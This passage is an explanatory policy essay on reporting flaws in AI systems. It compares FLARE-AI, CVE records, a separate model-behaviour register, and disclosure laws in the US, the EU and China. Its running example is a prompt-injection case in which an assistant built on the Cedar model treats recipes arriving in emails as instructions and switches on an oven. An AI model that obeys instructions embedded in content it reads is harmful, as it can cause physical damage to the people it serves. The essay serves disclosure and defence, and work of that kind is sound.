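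FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess. If the third answer is yes, the ordinary process stops and the finder gets advice on contacting the right authorities. Otherwise, she can download a machine-readable report or send it to the AI companies, coordinators and databases she selects. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy by default.

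For the oven, the answers might be no, yes and no. The researcher could send one report to HomeHand's supplier, the CERT Coordination Center and an incident database, instead of filling in a form for each. Longpre and colleagues found that filing duplicate reports is a burden, and saw little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

But she may not know that HomeHand runs on Cedar, and FLARE-AI can add a model's developer to the list of recipients only after someone names the model in a report. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or one product's reliance on another, so FLARE-AI does not yet handle cases like the oven well.

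FLARE-AI is also a reporting channel, not a database, so recipients still have to check the reports. Under H.R. 9333, NIST or a research institution would maintain the database, and stakeholders would set the criteria for inclusion. The bill does not specify who would confirm that HomeHand turns on an oven, and NIST would have to find the money. If a university took over the database, keeping it running could depend on winning another grant.

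The separate database would serve the appliance regulator better than a CVE Record, because a single entry could include the friend's recipe, the researcher's attack, the two success rates and any fires. The property company would be worse off, because its scanner would probably not read the new database and the company might leave version 4.1 in all 300 flats. The supplier could also request a CVE ID, but people could easily mistake the two entries for two flaws unless the entries referred to each other.

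Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and that large organisations will find it easier than small ones to process machine-readable reports. Judging by AVID, the more likely problem is that too few people will contribute entries or read them.

### Linking a CVE Record to a register of model behaviour

Under this design, the CVE List would cover the flaw in HomeHand, and another register would cover Cedar's tendency to treat recipes as instructions. The process could go as follows:

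1. The researcher files one report, which goes to a CNA and to the register.
2. The CNA finds that asking for confirmation closes the route, and assigns a CVE ID to HomeHand. The record lists version 4.2 as fixed.
3. The register's staff test Cedar, record how often it tries to turn on an appliance, and list other products known to use it.
4. The CVE Record links to the register's entry, and that entry gives the CVE ID.
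5. Cedar's developer retrains the model, and the register's staff repeat the tests. The CVE Record does not have to change.

The last step is an advantage. If the retrained model ignores all 200 recipes, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the same calculation as for any other set of trials with no failures. The register can report that figure with the test conditions. The CVE Record can list the vulnerability as "fixed" without implying anything about Cedar, because the owner's confirmation protects the oven however Cedar behaves.

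Suppliers and CNAs could start doing this without waiting for Congress. A CNA can already add a reference that points to a register, and CISA could perhaps add the link if the CNA leaves it out. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI's reports to be compatible with both CVE and AVID, which should make it easier to send the same facts to both.

A link is useful only if somebody follows it. The property company's scanner would report HomeHand 4.1, and an administrator could follow the link to learn more. A company that built its own heater control with Cedar would have to search the register, or keep an AI bill of materials that lists Cedar and compare it with the register automatically. The appliance regulator could start from either entry and find the other.

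The hardest part is deciding where each flaw goes. HomeHand's supplier might describe the problem as model behaviour to avoid a CVE ID, while the register's staff call it an application flaw and wait for the CNA to act. The flaw could then appear in neither catalogue. This resembles the dispute between the developer of the hospital's chatbot and the maker of its model, except that the people running the catalogues would also have a reason to pass the case on.

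Neither the CVE Program nor the register should refuse to list a flaw because the other already has. Some flaws would then appear in both, but that is a smaller problem than a flaw appearing in neither. Somebody would also have to keep the links between them working. If the register lost its funding, hundreds of CVE Records could point to pages that no longer exist, so each record should still make sense by itself.

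| | Extend CVE and the NVD | Build a separate database | Link the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Finders and suppliers, to a CNA | Anyone who notices a flaw or an accident | Anyone, ideally through one form |
| Who checks? | The CNA | The database's staff or volunteers | The CNA checks the application; the register's staff check the model |
| Who pays? | CISA, NIST and the CNAs | NIST or the institution that hosts it | Both groups, who must also maintain the links |
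| What can scanners use? | Product names and versions | Very little at first | The CVE Record's names and versions |
| What can regulators use? | Security flaws, with little about accidents | Flaws, accidents and test results | All of these, if somebody has connected them |
| How might it fail? | CNAs refuse safety problems, or too many reports overwhelm them | Few people contribute or look | Each catalogue leaves hard cases to the other |

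Linkage handles the oven best, mainly because the oven has two problems that different companies have to fix. It is less useful when the flaw is in one place. A CVE Record is enough for a PyTorch release that runs hostile code from a model file, and a register entry is enough for a model that is biased against certain countries. Cross-references are worth the effort only for cases that fall between these two, and nobody has a good count of how many there are.

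### Rules in the European Union and China

The EU already links catalogues of ordinary vulnerabilities. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. Each entry has a European identifier and gives the CVE ID where there is one, so a company can move between the two catalogues. This is easier than linking HomeHand to Cedar, because the European and CVE entries describe the same flaw in the same product.

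The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making some reports compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team through a shared platform, and the authorities do not automatically publish them.

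If HomeHand's supplier sold the product in Europe, it would have to report the flaw once it learned that strangers were using emails to turn on ovens. A researcher's demonstration would not trigger this duty, because nobody would have exploited the flaw maliciously. The friend's recipe probably wouldn't either, since the duty to report severe incidents concerns damage to a product's security. If the recipe led to a fire, product-safety law would more likely apply. The EU therefore separates security from safety, as the American catalogues do, but sets legal deadlines for security reports.

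The Act covers hosted services only in part. The servers that HomeHand depends on would count as part of the product, but the Act might not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires serious incidents to be reported, but only for systems classed as high-risk, which may not include an oven assistant. A finder cannot fulfil a company's duties by using FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a tool for coordination and not for legal compliance.

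China has put more emphasis on telling the government early. Under rules in force since September 2021, the supplier of a network product must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules apply whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, so they would cover the researcher's demonstration if HomeHand were a Chinese product and the ministry accepted this kind of flaw as a vulnerability.

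Under the same rules, finders generally may not publish a vulnerability before the supplier has offered a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai could tell an American company about a flaw in its model, but she probably could not send the same report to an American register until the details were public. A system designed to send each report to every interested party would therefore have to leave some of them out.
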